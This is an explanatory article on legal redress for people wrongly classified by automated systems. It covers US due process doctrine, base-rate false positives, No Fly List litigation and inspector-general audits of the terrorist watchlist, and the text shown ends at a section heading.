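# Redress for people wrongly classified by AI and other automated systems

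## What redress consists of and what US due process requires

Governments and companies use computers to sort people into categories such as possible terrorists, benefit fraudsters, bad credit risks and patients who no longer need care. Misclassification means putting a person in the wrong category. Redress covers everything that puts the mistake right, from telling the person about it to compensating them for the harm. Much of the US law on redress goes back to three Supreme Court decisions of the 1970s.

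Police arrested Edward Charles Davis III for shoplifting in June 1971. He pleaded not guilty, and the court shelved the charge without deciding it. In December 1972 two local police chiefs sent about 800 merchants a five-page flyer of mug shots under the heading "Active Shoplifters", with Davis's face and name on the second page. A judge dismissed the charge shortly afterwards. Davis kept his job, but his supervisor called him in to explain himself and warned him not to get into such a situation again. These facts come from *Paul v. Davis* (1976), which Davis lost in the Supreme Court. The chiefs chose the names without a computer, using a crude rule (an arrest in 1971 or 1972, or activity in "various criminal fields"), and the merchants could not check the result.

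### Four sources of error

A harmful label can be wrong because the data behind it are wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that lenders store inaccurate figures and applicants supply incorrect ones. A sound rule or model will then produce a wrong result even when it has identified the right person.

In other cases the data are accurate but belong to somebody else. Data-matching programs compare databases and estimate whether two sets of personal details describe the same person. The legal scholar Danielle Citron recounts in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that one such program, the Federal Parent Locator Service, wrongly named people as owing child support, and that the authorities garnished the wages of some of them without notifying them first. Airline passengers face the same problem. When a traveller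 complains about the No Fly List, the US government's list of people who may not board aircraft, officials must first establish whether the traveller is on it or only resembles someone who is, as Judge Pillard describes in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026).

A system can also identify the right person and have accurate facts about them, but make a wrong prediction. For example, a bank may expect an applicant to default when they would have repaid. A system of fixed rules may not make predictions, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate facts if the programmers coded a rule incorrectly.

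Finally, a label may have been accurate once but now be out of date. When the police printed their flyer, Davis did have a charge outstanding, though he was not a shoplifter. A court soon dismissed the charge, but the dismissal did not by itself remove or correct the flyers already in the shops.

The evidence a person needs to correct an error depends largely on its source. A bank statement can disprove a debt, a passport can disprove a mistaken identity match, and a newer record can correct an outdated one. A prediction is much harder to refute, because the person has to show what would have happened, or at least that the evidence never supported the prediction.

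### Why rare categories produce many false positives

When a system searches a large population for very few people, most of its flags can be wrong even if its overall accuracy is high. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets, and its system detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 targets and about 1,000 other people, so only about 8% of its flags will be right. The agency could still truthfully advertise that the system sorted 99.9% of people correctly.

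If *b* is the share of real targets in the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. With 10,000 targets in the million instead of 100, the same system would produce 9,000 right flags and 990 wrong ones, so about 90% would be right. With 100 targets, the false alarm rate would have to fall about elevenfold, to about 0.009%, for half the flags to be right.

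These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for name matching, fixed rules and machine learning. If an official who hears appeals in such a system presumes that each flag is correct, the presumption will be false about eleven times in twelve, provided the people who appeal resemble the flagged group as a whole. A smaller share of flags will be wrong where the category is common, as with borrowers who miss payments. Errors can also recur for the same people. A traveller whose details resemble a listed person's will still resemble them next month, and Citron notes that such people could face detention every time they tried to board a plane.

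### Notice, appeal, correction and compensation

Notice means telling a person what was decided about them, on what grounds, and how to challenge it. An appeal puts the decision before someone with the power to change it. Correction means fixing the wrong record or decision, including the copies that others hold. In Davis's case, that would have meant reaching 800 merchants. Compensation pays for the harm done in the meantime.

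People often get one of these without the others. Juan DeJesus, a New Yorker on welfare, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. According to the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), officials restored the payments the day after he filed his complaint, but the court's record did not show that anyone had settled whether he used drugs, so he may still have been classed as a drug user.

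Contestability also differs from recourse, and the difference matters because institutions can offer recourse and call it an answer to error. A bank might refuse a woman a loan because her file shows an unpaid debt. If the debt is hers, she can pay it off, apply again and get the loan. This is recourse, which lets her get a better decision next time by changing her circumstances but treats the refusal as correct. If the debt belongs to a stranger, she needs contestability, which is the ability to show that the refusal was wrong and have the bank reverse it. Recourse alone is a poor remedy for a misclassified person, since this woman would have to pay a stranger's debt to get the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues, who formally define both ideas, observe that researchers on explainable AI have concentrated on recourse and comparatively neglected contestability.

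### Goldberg v. Kelly and the hearing before the harm

Procedural due process is the US constitutional rule that government may not take away life, liberty or property without fair procedure. It rests on the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states. It does not ordinarily bind a private bank or insurer, whose customers have to rely on statutes and contracts.

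For a long time, courts decided what was fair case by case. In a 1908 dispute over a local tax in Denver, the Supreme Court gave landowners a right to argue their objections in person, however briefly, but did not explain why the Constitution required that much and no more, as Lawson, Ferguson and Montero recount in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!* Seven years later, the Court held that an agency owes no individual hearing when it acts by a general rule. The distinction between applying a rule to one person and making a rule for everyone has shaped administrative law since, but computer code fits it badly.

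Goldberg required much more for people on welfare. New York City gave recipients seven days' notice, with reasons, before it stopped their payments, and let them send a written statement to a higher official. They could not appear in person or question witnesses until a hearing held after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because cutting off aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to find money for food and rent also makes it harder to challenge the agency's decision.

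The justices required a hearing, though not a trial. Recipients had to get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to speak and to confront hostile witnesses, with a lawyer if they could find one. The official in charge had to be impartial, have taken no part in the decision under review, decide only on evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons. Written statements were not enough, because most recipients lacked the schooling to write effectively and could not use a letter to respond to whatever seemed to be troubling the official.

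The majority accepted that all this would cost money and that some of the benefits paid during disputes would go to ineligible people who could never repay them. Justice Black objected in dissent that officials would have to keep paying even deliberate frauds until the hearing. He also objected that the majority had balanced interests according to its own sense of fairness, with "nothing that indicates what tomorrow's balance will be".

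### Mathews v. Eldridge and the three factors

Black had a point, since the balance shifted within six years. George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ceased. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. It stopped his benefits anyway. He sued for a Goldberg-style hearing before any cut-off, won in two lower courts, and lost 6–2 at the Supreme Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

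The opinion set out what is now called the Mathews test. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of additional safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

In Eldridge's case, the Supreme Court found the private interest weaker than in Goldberg. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the majority supposed that a worker who lost them might have savings, family income or other public aid, though it conceded that the wait for a final decision exceeded a year. The majority also doubted that an oral hearing would do much to reduce errors, because medical reports settle most disability cases. The agency had already told Eldridge its reasons and offered his representative full access to the file. The Court warned that the cost of protecting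 the undeserving "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the majority's argument about limited hardship speculative. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and parents and children were sleeping in one bed. The law provided for back pay, but it would come too late to prevent such hardship.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes, mostly because they used different denominators. Claimants who appealed after the agency had reconsidered and confirmed its decision won 58.6% of the time. Reversals at all stages amounted to 12.2% of all benefit denials. About three-quarters of those reversals happened at the reconsideration stage, where the median wait was two months, and excluding them lowered the figure to 3.3%.

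None of these is the true error rate. The 12.2% is calculated as if everyone who never appealed had been rightly refused, which nobody had checked. The majority cautioned that the figures could also overstate error, because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. A reversal therefore did not prove that the original decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. Both cautions seem right, so one can infer rather little about accuracy from a reversal rate (the share of appealed decisions changed in the appellant's favour) without knowing who appeals and what evidence they are allowed to add.

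### Paul v. Davis and the label that only circulates

The Supreme Court decided the photographer's case a month after Eldridge's. It held, by five votes to three, that damage to reputation alone, without a more tangible loss such as a job, does not deprive a person of liberty or property. The Constitution therefore gave Davis no right to a hearing about the flyer, though he could sue the police chiefs for defamation in state court. The majority feared that a ruling for Davis would have no logical stopping place and would turn every injury by an official into a constitutional case.

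Due process applies where the label also removes a legal right. The majority distinguished an earlier Wisconsin case in which a stigmatising official label also barred a person from buying alcohol. Lawyers call this combination "stigma-plus". A benefits agency that acts on its own automated fraud flag must therefore provide fair procedure, but an agency that only passes the flag to others to act on may owe the person nothing under the Constitution. Both 1976 decisions remain in force, and Pillard applied them to the No Fly List in April 2026.

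### The case against Mathews, and its defence

Critics of Mathews object above all that it lets the government deny people a hearing when the gain in accuracy would be too small to justify the expense. Jerry Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, complained that the justices had focused on technique and neglected the values that due process serves. People care about being heard even when it does not change the result, and Mashaw argued that shutting them out harms their dignity and self-respect. A test concerned only with accuracy ignores this harm. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues similarly about automation that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights because a utilitarian projection shows them better off. A more technical objection is that the test weighs hardship, probability of error and administrative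 cost against one another, although they have no common unit.

Lawson and colleagues concede nearly all of this and defend the decision on other grounds. The justices took the three factors from the government's brief. Government lawyers had chosen them because they expected to beat Eldridge on those points, and the trade union federation that filed a brief on Eldridge's side agreed that they were the right ones. On this reading, the factors are a structure for arguing about fairness, not a formula for deciding it, and nothing in the opinion prevents a court from adding dignity to the list.

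This is a persuasive account of the 1976 opinion but a less reassuring guide to what courts do now. Lawson and colleagues themselves show that the justices were treating the factors as a decision procedure by 1981. One advantage of the framework's looseness is that judges can revisit old answers. *Adaptable Due Process* suggests that they may need to do so for welfare, where automated eligibility decisions have become difficult to challenge and cuts to legal aid have left few recipients with a lawyer.

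### What automation does to the doctrine

Citron's *Technological Due Process* was the first full account of how automation strains both individual hearings and rulemaking. Citron notes that some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so agencies could not give people notice of why they had lost a benefit. Hearing officers also tend to presume that the computer is right. Expert testimony about the program could shake that presumption, but Citron expects a court applying Mathews to refuse it because it is expensive.

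An invented example shows why this is a flaw in the accounting. Suppose an expert examination of a benefits program costs $200,000, and a faulty line of code has cost each of 500 people $2,000. No single claimant can justify an examination that costs a hundred times their loss, but together they lost $1,000,000, five times its cost. Traditional due process analysis assumes that the main cost of a safeguard recurs in every case, as with hearings, whereas the cost of understanding a program is mostly incurred once and the benefit grows with the number of people affected. Under the Mathews opinion, judges should consider the generality of cases and not the rare exception, so a court could add up the losses. It would need to know that the 500 cases shared a cause, though, and an individual claimant can hardly show that without an audit trail.

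Automation also makes it harder to separate making a rule from applying it. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that cross-referred to further exceptions. A programmer who codes the three-month limit but omits the exceptions has in effect made a new rule, without public comment and probably without meaning to. Colorado's benefits system, which went live in September 2004, issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect determinations and calculations, many of them because programmers had mistranslated rules into code. The state's food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, against a national rate of about 5.5%. Even after years of repairs, the people affected could not easily tell whether the computer had used the wrong facts or misapplied the law. Citron proposes relying less on adversarial hearings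 and more on officials who investigate the quality of the system.

Colorado's system and several others that have produced the best evidence on redress used no machine learning. Their evidence still applies to AI because much of what goes wrong happens after the classification. Institutional design affects whether a letter gives reasons, whether the reviewer defers to the machine, whether payments continue during the appeal and whether a correction reaches every copy of the record. A person who loses benefits because of a machine-learning model faces the same issues as Colorado's claimants did.

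The analogy is weakest on what counts as an error. A lawyer can compare a coded rule with the statute behind it, and correcting a discrepancy once helps everyone it affected. Whether a match is false also has a definite answer, since the traveller either is the listed person or is not. A machine-learning model, by contrast, estimates a probability, and the institution picks a threshold knowing that some people beyond it will be misjudged. Freiesleben and colleagues add that several models equally supported by the data can give the same applicant different results, so a refusal may depend on which model the bank happened to adopt. There is no statute to compare the model with, and a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

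## The No Fly List in court

Officials choose the names on the No Fly List, and computers then check airline passengers against it. A federal agency or a foreign ally first nominates someone for the terrorist watchlist, a dataset of known and suspected terrorists that held more than a million names in 2024. The Screening Center, which the FBI runs in coordination with other departments, accepts or rejects the nomination. It also decides which people on the watchlist go on the No Fly List.

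To put a person on the watchlist, the Center needs a "reasonable suspicion" that he or she is a known or suspected terrorist. Police need the same degree of suspicion to stop somebody briefly in the street. A hunch is not enough, but the evidence can fall well short of making the suspicion probably true. To be put on the No Fly List, a person must also meet at least one of four criteria, which Henderson (2026) sets out in *Khalid v. Blanche*. The person must pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, of domestic terrorism against the US homeland, of international terrorism against US government facilities or staff abroad, or of any violent terrorism that he or she is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

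A listing is a prediction, so a harmless person can meet the criteria. In *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), four listed men complained that officials may list somebody they think is probably not a threat, as long as he might be one. Two experts for the men knew of no method that reliably predicts terrorism. Judges who review a listing ask whether the suspicion was reasonable, not whether the person is dangerous, so an innocent traveller can lose a properly conducted appeal. Similarly, a bank can apply its threshold correctly and still reject a loan applicant who would have repaid.

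People on the No Fly List may not fly on US carriers or on any flight that enters US airspace. *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a decision by Judge Anna Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, describes how this affected several Americans. Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran, could not fly home from Egypt in April 2010. He missed the medical evaluations that his disability benefits depended on, and his payments fell from $899 a month to nothing. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran whom an airline turned away in Bogotá, lost a job offer in Qatar because he could not get home for a medical examination. He eventually travelled from Colombia to California by other means. The trip took 12 days, and officials of several countries detained and searched him on the way.

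People on the watchlist but not the No Fly List can still fly. They may face extra screening at airports and borders, searches of their phones and laptops, and closer checks when they or their relatives apply for visas.

### Ibrahim v. DHS and a mistake that lasted nine years

In November 2004 an FBI agent filled out a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford University student, on the No Fly List. Officials stopped her from boarding a plane, and she spent time in custody. They took her off the list soon after she was added, but the State Department revoked her student visa in January 2005 because of a "law enforcement interest in her as a potential terrorist".

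By February 2006 the government had determined that Ibrahim had no connection to terrorism, but it kept her on the wider watchlist until that September. It put her back shortly afterwards and removed her again in May 2007. In October 2009 officials nominated her again, this time under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard. She applied for a visa that year and received a refusal with the word "Terrorist" handwritten on it.

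Nobody discovered the original mistake until 2013, seven years after Ibrahim sued. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to purge every reference to the 2004 listing from all its databases. This was a full correction because it covered the copies too. But after reading classified material, Alsup declined to overturn the visa refusal, although the government had conceded that Ibrahim posed no threat to national security.

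In 2013 her daughter, a US citizen, could not board a flight to the United States because her name was also in the dataset. Border officials found the error within six minutes and corrected it the next day. Technical difficulty in changing a record can hardly explain why the mother's case took nine years.

### Redress before 2015, and why a court struck it down

Travellers complain about screening errors through the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Before 2015, a traveller filled in a form and sent identification. If the details matched or nearly matched a watchlist entry, staff passed the complaint to the Screening Center, which decided whether the traveller was the listed person and, if so, whether to keep the entry. The traveller then received a letter saying the review was complete. Officials would not confirm or deny that the traveller was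 on a list, give reasons, or offer any assurance about future flights.

Some travellers could go on to a federal appeals court. The government gave the judges its file but showed travellers only the papers they had submitted themselves. The rest was ex parte evidence, meaning evidence that the judge sees but the person challenging the decision does not.

Latif, Knaeble and eleven others challenged this procedure, and Brown ruled for them in June 2014. Applying the Mathews test, she gave great weight to their freedom to fly abroad. She also found that the flying ban had taken away a legal right as well as stigmatizing them, while the photographer in *Paul v. Davis* had suffered only stigma. She thought their stigma was milder than his because only people near the gate see an airline turn a passenger away.

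The government argued that errors were unlikely because the Center updated the watchlist daily, audited it regularly and reviewed any entry a traveller complained about. Brown cited Ibrahim's case, in which the error had persisted despite these checks. She also found the design flawed, because reasonable suspicion is a low standard and the file held only one side of the story. A listed person might easily explain the damaging fact, but would not know that an explanation was needed. Going to court did not help, because the judges read the same one-sided file and applied the same low standard.

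Brown accepted that the government's interest in security was also very strong. She resolved the conflict by looking at how officials had treated others suspected of links to terrorism. When the Treasury froze the assets of two charities, and when the aviation authorities revoked two foreign pilots' certificates, the targets received at least some of the relevant material. Officials had therefore been able to protect secrets without withholding everything. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016) notes that other courts also found the old procedure unconstitutional.

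She left the government to design a replacement. She suggested unclassified summaries or disclosure to lawyers with security clearance, and acknowledged that officials might sometimes have to withhold everything. The government appealed but soon withdrew the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

*Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the plaintiffs, describes the immediate result. In October 2014 officials told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list and gave the other six summaries of the reasons for their listing. The seven had litigated for more than four years to get that answer. It does not prove that their listings had been mistakes, because the Center also removes people when the evidence against them no longer meets the criteria.

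### The procedure since 2015

Under the revised procedure for US citizens and lawful permanent residents, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs DHS TRIP, first asks the Center whether the traveller is on the No Fly List. Most applicants go no further, since about 98% of inquiries have no connection with anyone on the watchlist. A traveller who is on the No Fly List receives a letter confirming it and offering more information.

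Travellers who ask for more information receive a second letter with the criterion that officials applied and, if they judge it safe, an unclassified summary of the evidence. The traveller can reply in writing and send supporting documents. The Center reviews the reply and may remove the person from the list. If it wants to keep the listing, it sends a recommendation to the TSA Administrator, who can uphold the listing, end it or ask the Center for more information. The Administrator's final order gives reasons as far as security allows, and the traveller normally has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

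This procedure can work even when officials disclose very little. Pillard cites the case of Tarhuni, who learned from the letter he received only that officials wanted to know why he had gone to Libya in 2011 and 2012 and what he had done there. He replied with a detailed account, and officials took him off the list based on information that included his reply. He already knew the relevant facts, so he only needed to learn which travel had worried them.

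At the final stage, the Administrator depends for most of the evidence on the Center, which made the listing. Henderson describes the Administrator's work as an independent review of all the information supporting the listing. Pillard, who dissented in that case, argued that the Administrator sees mainly the traveller's submissions and whatever the Center passes on, which may not be its whole intelligence file. The Administrator may be impartial in the sense that *Goldberg v. Kelly* required, but the review is less independent than Henderson's description suggests.

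### Kashem v. Barr and the limits on withholding evidence

In the *Opinion and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, Brown found that the new procedure met most of her requirements in principle. She then made the government explain, in a classified filing, what it had withheld from the remaining plaintiffs and why. After reading the filing, she ruled against the plaintiffs. Four of the men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and lost in October 2019.

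Three of the four men had received fairly specific accusations, such as weapons training in Somalia or support for a cleric the US had designated a terrorist. The fourth learned only that his 2010 trip to Yemen worried the government. Fisher, writing for the court, stressed that nobody had charged or convicted the men and that no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

The plaintiffs first asked the court to require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than reasonable suspicion. Judge Fisher conceded that the government had found no case in which reasonable suspicion justified so serious a loss of liberty. Courts accept that standard for brief intrusions such as street stops, but a flying ban has no fixed end. The court upheld the standard anyway because Congress had told the TSA to keep people who "may be" a threat off aircraft. It considered this a reasonable decision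 about who should bear the risk of error.

The court's rules on disclosure favour travellers. A listed person is presumptively entitled to all the reasons for the listing and to the original evidence, including anything that points to innocence. Officials may withhold a reason or a piece of evidence only if it is classified and bears on national security, and only if they cannot reasonably reduce the unfairness by providing a summary or showing the material to a lawyer with security clearance. They must generally hand over unclassified evidence itself rather than a summary. If they claim secrecy, the judge should make them explain what they have withheld, why, and why no milder measure would do.

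These rules did not help the four men. They had received none of the original evidence, even where it was unclassified, but the court held that any error was harmless. The judges had read the secret filings and were not persuaded that the unclassified evidence would have helped the men undermine their listings. They also decided that even a summary was impossible in the Yemen case. They did not rule out live hearings for other travellers, but refused one here because a witness under cross-examination might accidentally reveal a foreign source or an intelligence method.

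The finding of harmless error is the weakest part of the opinion. Judges can tell from the government's file how strong the evidence looks, but they cannot know what the accused man would have produced in reply. One point in the government's favour is that none of the four men had sent any evidence with his written response, though three had been told enough to try.

### What Saad bin Khalid was told

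The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in *Busic v. TSA* (2023) that DHS TRIP gives people on the No Fly List constitutionally adequate process. It applied that ruling to Saad bin Khalid in April 2026.

Khalid is a US citizen of Pakistani descent who moved between the two countries as a child. FBI agents questioned him after a flight to the United States in 2012, when he was 16 or 17. In 2019 an airline refused to fly him from Pakistan to the United States, and he applied to DHS TRIP. The summary he received in January 2022 cited concerns about his "association with a known terrorist organization", which officials did not name. It also cited his "candor" in the 2012 interview about his contacts and activities in Pakistan since 2008, when he was about 12.

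His lawyer replied that Khalid had been a minor at the interview and had answered truthfully to the best of his recollection. The lawyer added that Khalid had no association with foreign terrorists, no wish to harm the United States and no capacity to carry out an attack. Khalid probably couldn't have offered more than this general denial without knowing which organisation or answers officials had in mind. The Administrator upheld the listing in June 2022.

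The government filed a redacted record in public and gave the rest to the judges ex parte, without showing it to the other side. The withheld part contained law enforcement material from the FBI and the border agency, information the TSA considers sensitive for security, and classified intelligence. Officials filed detailed declarations to justify withholding the first two kinds. They made no specific case for the classified material, so the judges read it and decided for themselves that it should stay secret. Pillard, writing for a unanimous court, acknowledged that judges should rely on ex parte evidence only in "the most extraordinary circumstances", but found enough precedent for doing so in aviation security cases.

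The Mathews analysis was brief and followed *Busic*, where the court had decided that national security outweighs "individual travel preferences" because people can travel by other means. Pillard did not separately consider how much a fuller summary might have reduced the risk of error in Khalid's case, although the test calls for this. The argument about other transport is also weaker when applied to Khalid, who was living in Pakistan. Fisher had recognised that flying is often the only practical way to cross great distances.

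Khalid's reputation claim failed because he did not argue that he had also lost a legal right. Brown had accepted in 2014 that the flying ban was such a loss, so the claim might have gone further if he had made that argument.

Khalid also argued that the evidence could not support the listing, and guessed that officials had relied on statements by his estranged mother. The court reviewed the facts deferentially, asking only whether a reasonable person might accept the evidence as adequate, and upheld the Administrator's decision. Khalid cannot tell from the summary or the opinion whether his guess was right.

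The secret review gave Khalid one protection, because the judges could check a record that he could not see. He complained that the listing standards let officials consider race and religion. Government policy forbids nominations based "solely" on those grounds, which leaves room for them to play some part. The Administrator denied listing him for being a young Muslim man with Pakistani roots, and the judges found from the record that the TSA had acted on permissible factors.

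### The case for secrecy and the reply

Much of the evidence behind a listing comes from informants, foreign governments and intercepted communications. A summary detailed enough to rebut may also expose its source. If only three people heard a conversation, a suspect who learns that the government knows about it can work out who talked. The informant may then be in danger, and others may stop cooperating. Officials cannot always prevent this by editing the file, because sensitive and harmless facts often appear in the same report, and sometimes the report's subject is itself classified.

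Better notice also helps the guilty, because officials do not know which applicants are innocent and must disclose to a real plotter whatever they would disclose to a wrongly listed traveller. Disclosing the evidence only to a security-cleared lawyer reduces this risk but does not remove it. Fisher cites a Supreme Court case in which disclosure to a small number of lawyers led to the unauthorised release of military secrets. Wrongly clearing someone could also do more harm than keeping an innocent person from flying, because the person cleared might destroy an aircraft. Finally, judges still see the evidence withheld from the traveller, and they can demand explanations and send a weak case back.

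The plaintiffs reply that nobody can rebut evidence they have not seen. Judges can check whether the file supports the suspicion, but the file contains only what officials collected. It may not show that a witness had a grudge, that a confession was coerced or that a suspicious trip had an innocent purpose. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in 2012 about undisclosed classified evidence used against an Islamic charity, saying that one would be "hard pressed to design a procedure more likely to result in erroneous deprivations".

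After the men lost *Kashem*, Hina Shamsi of the ACLU accused the government of hiding behind "overblown secrecy claims". Each of the four had been unable to fly for more than nine years, and none had faced a criminal charge in that time. The history of DHS TRIP gives Shamsi's view some support. Until Brown's ruling, the government would not tell Americans whether they were on the No Fly List, but it has routinely told them since 2015.

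The reply is most convincing where the evidence concerns something the traveller already knows about, such as a trip or an interview with the FBI. Tarhuni cleared himself because officials told him which trip had concerned them. The reply is less convincing where disclosure would identify an informant, and the government's case there seems to me hard to answer.

Khalid's case could fall on either side, because only the judges know whether naming the organisation would have exposed a source. Nobody who had read the secret file was there to argue the point for him, though a lawyer with security clearance could have done so. Such lawyers usually cannot tell their clients what they have read, but as the Ninth Circuit put it, "limited utility is very different from no utility".

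### Lawsuits after the government removes a name

The Center can take a plaintiff off the No Fly List at any time, including during a lawsuit. It removed Yonas Fikre during his suit, in which he alleged that officials had listed him partly because of his religion. The government declared that it would not relist him "based on the currently available information" and argued that the case was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under the declaration, Fikre's past conduct might no longer justify a listing, but the government could still list him again for the same allegedly unlawful reasons.

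The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Moharam v. TSA* (2025). Moharam had asked the court only to overturn the Administrator's order keeping him on the list. When the Center removed him, its decision replaced that order, so the court had nothing to overturn. A removed traveller can therefore continue a case that challenges the reasons for the original listing, but not one that challenges only the redress decision.

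Saadiq Long's case shows how much this distinction can matter. Long, a US citizen, served in the Air Force for nearly eleven years and converted to Islam while stationed in Turkey. In 2015 he sued over his listing. The TSA upheld it in 2019, citing training he had taken part in and his arrest near the Syrian border, and the Center removed him the following year. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, held in 2022 that the removal had ended his No Fly claims. *Long v. Bondi* (Rushing, 2025) explains that the court had to reverse itself after *Fikre*. Long had alleged religious and racial discrimination in the original listing, and the government had given him the same limited assurance it gave Fikre. In August 2025 the court sent his claims back for trial-level review.

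### Who can hear a challenge to the wider watchlist

People who are on the watchlist but can still fly have a weaker constitutional claim. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that delays and searches at airports and borders had not deprived a group of US citizens of a protected liberty. Their reputational claim also failed, because the government shares watchlist status with other agencies but does not publish it. The ruling follows the reasoning of *Paul v. Davis*, although a label shared only among officials can still do harm.

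Local police can see watchlist entries through an FBI database. After Long came off the No Fly List, officers in Oklahoma City stopped him five times between November 2022 and January 2023. The police department later agreed not to stop people solely because of a watchlist entry. Rushing held that neither these stops nor the sharing of his status gave Long standing, which is the right to sue over a concrete injury that a court can remedy. He did have standing as a truck driver, because the TSA had delayed and then provisionally refused two credentials he had applied for, one for entering secure transport sites and one for carrying hazardous materials.

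The government argued that Long had sued in the wrong court, because a federal statute requires challenges to TSA orders to go directly to the appeals courts, not the district (trial) courts. Rushing answered that Long was challenging the Center's decision to list him, and the statute does not cover the Center. The district court could order the Center to remove him without reviewing any TSA decision about his credentials. The 2019 order on his No Fly status did not prevent the district court from hearing the case either, because the Center had already replaced that order.

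Khalid lost on this issue in his second D.C. Circuit case, decided on the same day as the first. Henderson, writing for two of the three judges, accepted that he had suffered real injuries from the watchlist, including searches at land borders and a delay to his wife's visa. But nobody can be on the No Fly List without being on the watchlist, so if a district court ordered the Center to take Khalid off the watchlist, he would also come off the No Fly List and the TSA's order would lose its effect. Only an appeals court may set that order aside, so the district court could not give him the remedy he needed. The appeals court had no power over the Center. Henderson called this an "ordering problem" because Khalid had to get off the No Fly List before he could challenge the watchlist.

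Pillard dissented, arguing that the statute determines which court reviews TSA orders and does not protect those orders from the side effects of other lawsuits. *Moharam* had already established that the Center can make a TSA order pointless by removing someone, so she thought a district court should be able to order the Center to do so. She also objected that the majority's approach left the original decision, made by the agency with the fullest evidence, unreviewed while protecting a later decision based on a narrower file. Even the government had not argued that Khalid must win his No Fly case first.

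The two appeals courts reasoned differently, but their rulings do not directly conflict, because Khalid had a TSA order keeping him on the No Fly List and Long no longer did. Rushing looked at which agency's decision the plaintiff was challenging, while Henderson looked at what would happen to the other agency's order if the plaintiff won. Pillard's reading seems better, since it leaves each agency's decision open to review by some court.

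The practical damage may be limited, because the Center reviews every US person's entry twice a year and each new decision replaces the last. Pillard therefore thought Khalid could immediately file a new suit in the district court against both listings, and the majority accepted that route in principle. But Khalid would be starting again seven years after the airline turned him away. He would also have to avoid DHS TRIP in the meantime, because another TSA order upholding his listing would again bar him from the district court.

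## What audits of the terrorist watchlist found

In *Latif v. Holder*, the government argued that mistakes were unlikely because of the Screening Center's regular audits. Outside auditors had already found that the Center's routine checks missed many errors, though the Center did much better when it reviewed records thoroughly.

The first audit appeared in June 2005, eighteen months after the Center opened. In *Watching the Watchlist*, his 2007 testimony to the Senate, Justice Department Inspector General Fine said the Center had started in a hurry and relied on staff lent by other agencies, who generally stayed only 60 to 90 days. The auditors found that its database lacked some names it should have included and held inaccurate or inconsistent details about other people. They made 40 recommendations, and the Center generally agreed with them.

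### Errors in the records

The watchlist grew from about 150,000 records in April 2004 to 724,442 in April 2007. One person can have several records, so the later figure covered about 300,000 people.

The second audit, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007), examined 105 records that had been through the Center's routine quality checks and reported that 38% still contained errors or inconsistencies.

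A person whose record contains an error may still belong on the watchlist. In 35 of the 105 records, identifying details differed between the watchlist and another agency's database. Five records contained the wrong instructions for officers on how to handle the person. Seven were missing from at least one screening system that should have had them, so a suspect might have passed through unnoticed. Some records had more than one fault. A wrong date of birth in a real suspect's record can still harm an innocent traveller who has a similar name and was born on that date. A record with accurate details may also describe someone harmless. The share of people wrongly listed could therefore have been well below 38% or above it.

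The 38% figure also does not describe the watchlist as a whole, because the auditors chose the records by judgment, not at random. The records that the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes in its method include 51 that the Center's staff had already marked as having problems, and the group sizes imply that at least a third of the 105 came from those 51. The figure is better evidence about the Center's checks, which were supposed to find and fix such problems.

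In September 2006 the Center itself discovered 2,682 records that it was not sending to any screening system, and 2,118 of them should not have been on the watchlist. The 2,118 records probably caused few stops, since officers at borders and airports could not see them. The Center took until April 2007 to delete them, and it had no regular process for finding obsolete records.

The FBI entered foreign terrorism suspects directly into a database that local police search, before the other agencies had vetted the names. Changes to the central watchlist did not pass automatically to these copies, so FBI staff had to correct or delete them separately. The auditors tested 25 such nominations and found 28 inconsistencies between systems, in 16 records. A person whom the Center had cleared could in principle still have appeared as a suspect when police searched the database.

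### The review that halved the No Fly List

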